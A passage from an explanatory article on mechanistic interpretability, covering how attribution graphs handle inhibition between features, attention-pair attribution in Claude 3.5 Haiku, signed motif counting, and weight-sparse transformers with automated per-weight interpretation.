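|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.54 | +1.0 |
| 10 | −0.0009 | +10.0 |

With weak suppression b still gets about half the credit it should. With strong suppression it gets almost none.

In one case study, Arora and colleagues also selected neurons in a way that excluded inhibition. To explain how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens. A neuron with a negative score can't meet this condition, however large its effect. Selecting by absolute value would fix that without extra computation, but researchers would have more neurons to interpret. The circuit already had 257, from which Arora and colleagues chose 23 by hand.

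Neurons also have drawbacks as nodes of an attribution graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one major family of transcoders when 10 to 100 units were active per token. But after a little training, models reduced to their most active neurons matched the original predictions better than transcoders did. The better choice of unit therefore depends on whether the aim is a readable graph or a close match to the original model.

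### Inhibition between active features

Some inhibition can be found without searching through inactive features. When a model attends less to a word, the features responsible can all be active, as when certain heads in GPT-2 small reduce attention to "John". Ordinary attribution graphs miss this kind of inhibition because they hold attention patterns fixed.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover it. If the query and key tokens are each described as a sum of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. A positive term increases attention to the key token, and a negative term reduces it.

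Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of attention heads responds to matching properties and another to mismatches. "Yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

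This method finds negative effects without a hypothesis about which features are involved, but it produces a very long list of feature pairs. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens. Words also compete for a head's attention, so one word may receive little because another has a higher score. Kamath and colleagues say they cannot yet identify the important inhibitory effects automatically and have to look for them by hand. They also had to train a sparse autoencoder for every layer, and effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear in this version.

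Redundancy is a problem here too. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's attention heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". They suspect that other heads take over when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

Counting motifs could help with sorting long lists of edges. A motif is a small wiring pattern that appears more often in a network than in comparable random networks. In a feedforward loop, A affects C both directly and through B. The standard count of three-node motifs uses only the direction of the edges, so it doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition. With signs included, a feedforward loop has eight versions, and in four of them A's direct and indirect effects on C oppose each other. Flagging those four would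 point to places where features compete, without requiring a hypothesis and with little computation once the graph exists. Counting motifs could not reveal a suppressed feature, because a motif can only contain nodes that are in the graph.

### Training models with few weights

A more radical option is to train a model whose inhibition is easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few incoming connections, so a researcher can list everything that might suppress it, including redundant suppressors like b and d, without running a prompt.

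One circuit in the sparse models determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces one signal that is active after either mark, and another that is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the closing one. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. For tasks like this one, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

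Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the quotation-mark circuit without examples of the task. They doubt that anyone could do the same for a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 connections and whose other components add 1,217 more. Analysing each circuit by hand took about a day. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to explain the most capable models in full. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ones, with links that translate between their activations, and suggest using this approach to study narrow but important behaviours such as deception.

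Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automate part of the analysis. They set one weight to 0, run the model over a large sample of text and record where its predictions change. A language model then proposes a rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. By their strictest measure, which uses new text, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary model Pythia-70m.

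The test treats positive and negative weights alike, and it needs no hypothesis about the task. It can detect inhibition that the co-occurrence filter discards. If b keeps c off, setting the weight from b to c to 0 lets c become active, and the predictions change wherever c matters. A redundant suppressor d is less of a problem than on a single prompt, because a large sample may include texts where b is active and d is not. If b and d are always active together, the test still misses both.

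The compute the method needs grows with the number of weights, since each weight requires its own pass over the text and up to 100 proposed rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the number of non-zero weights in a sparse model in the tens of thousands, while Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights.
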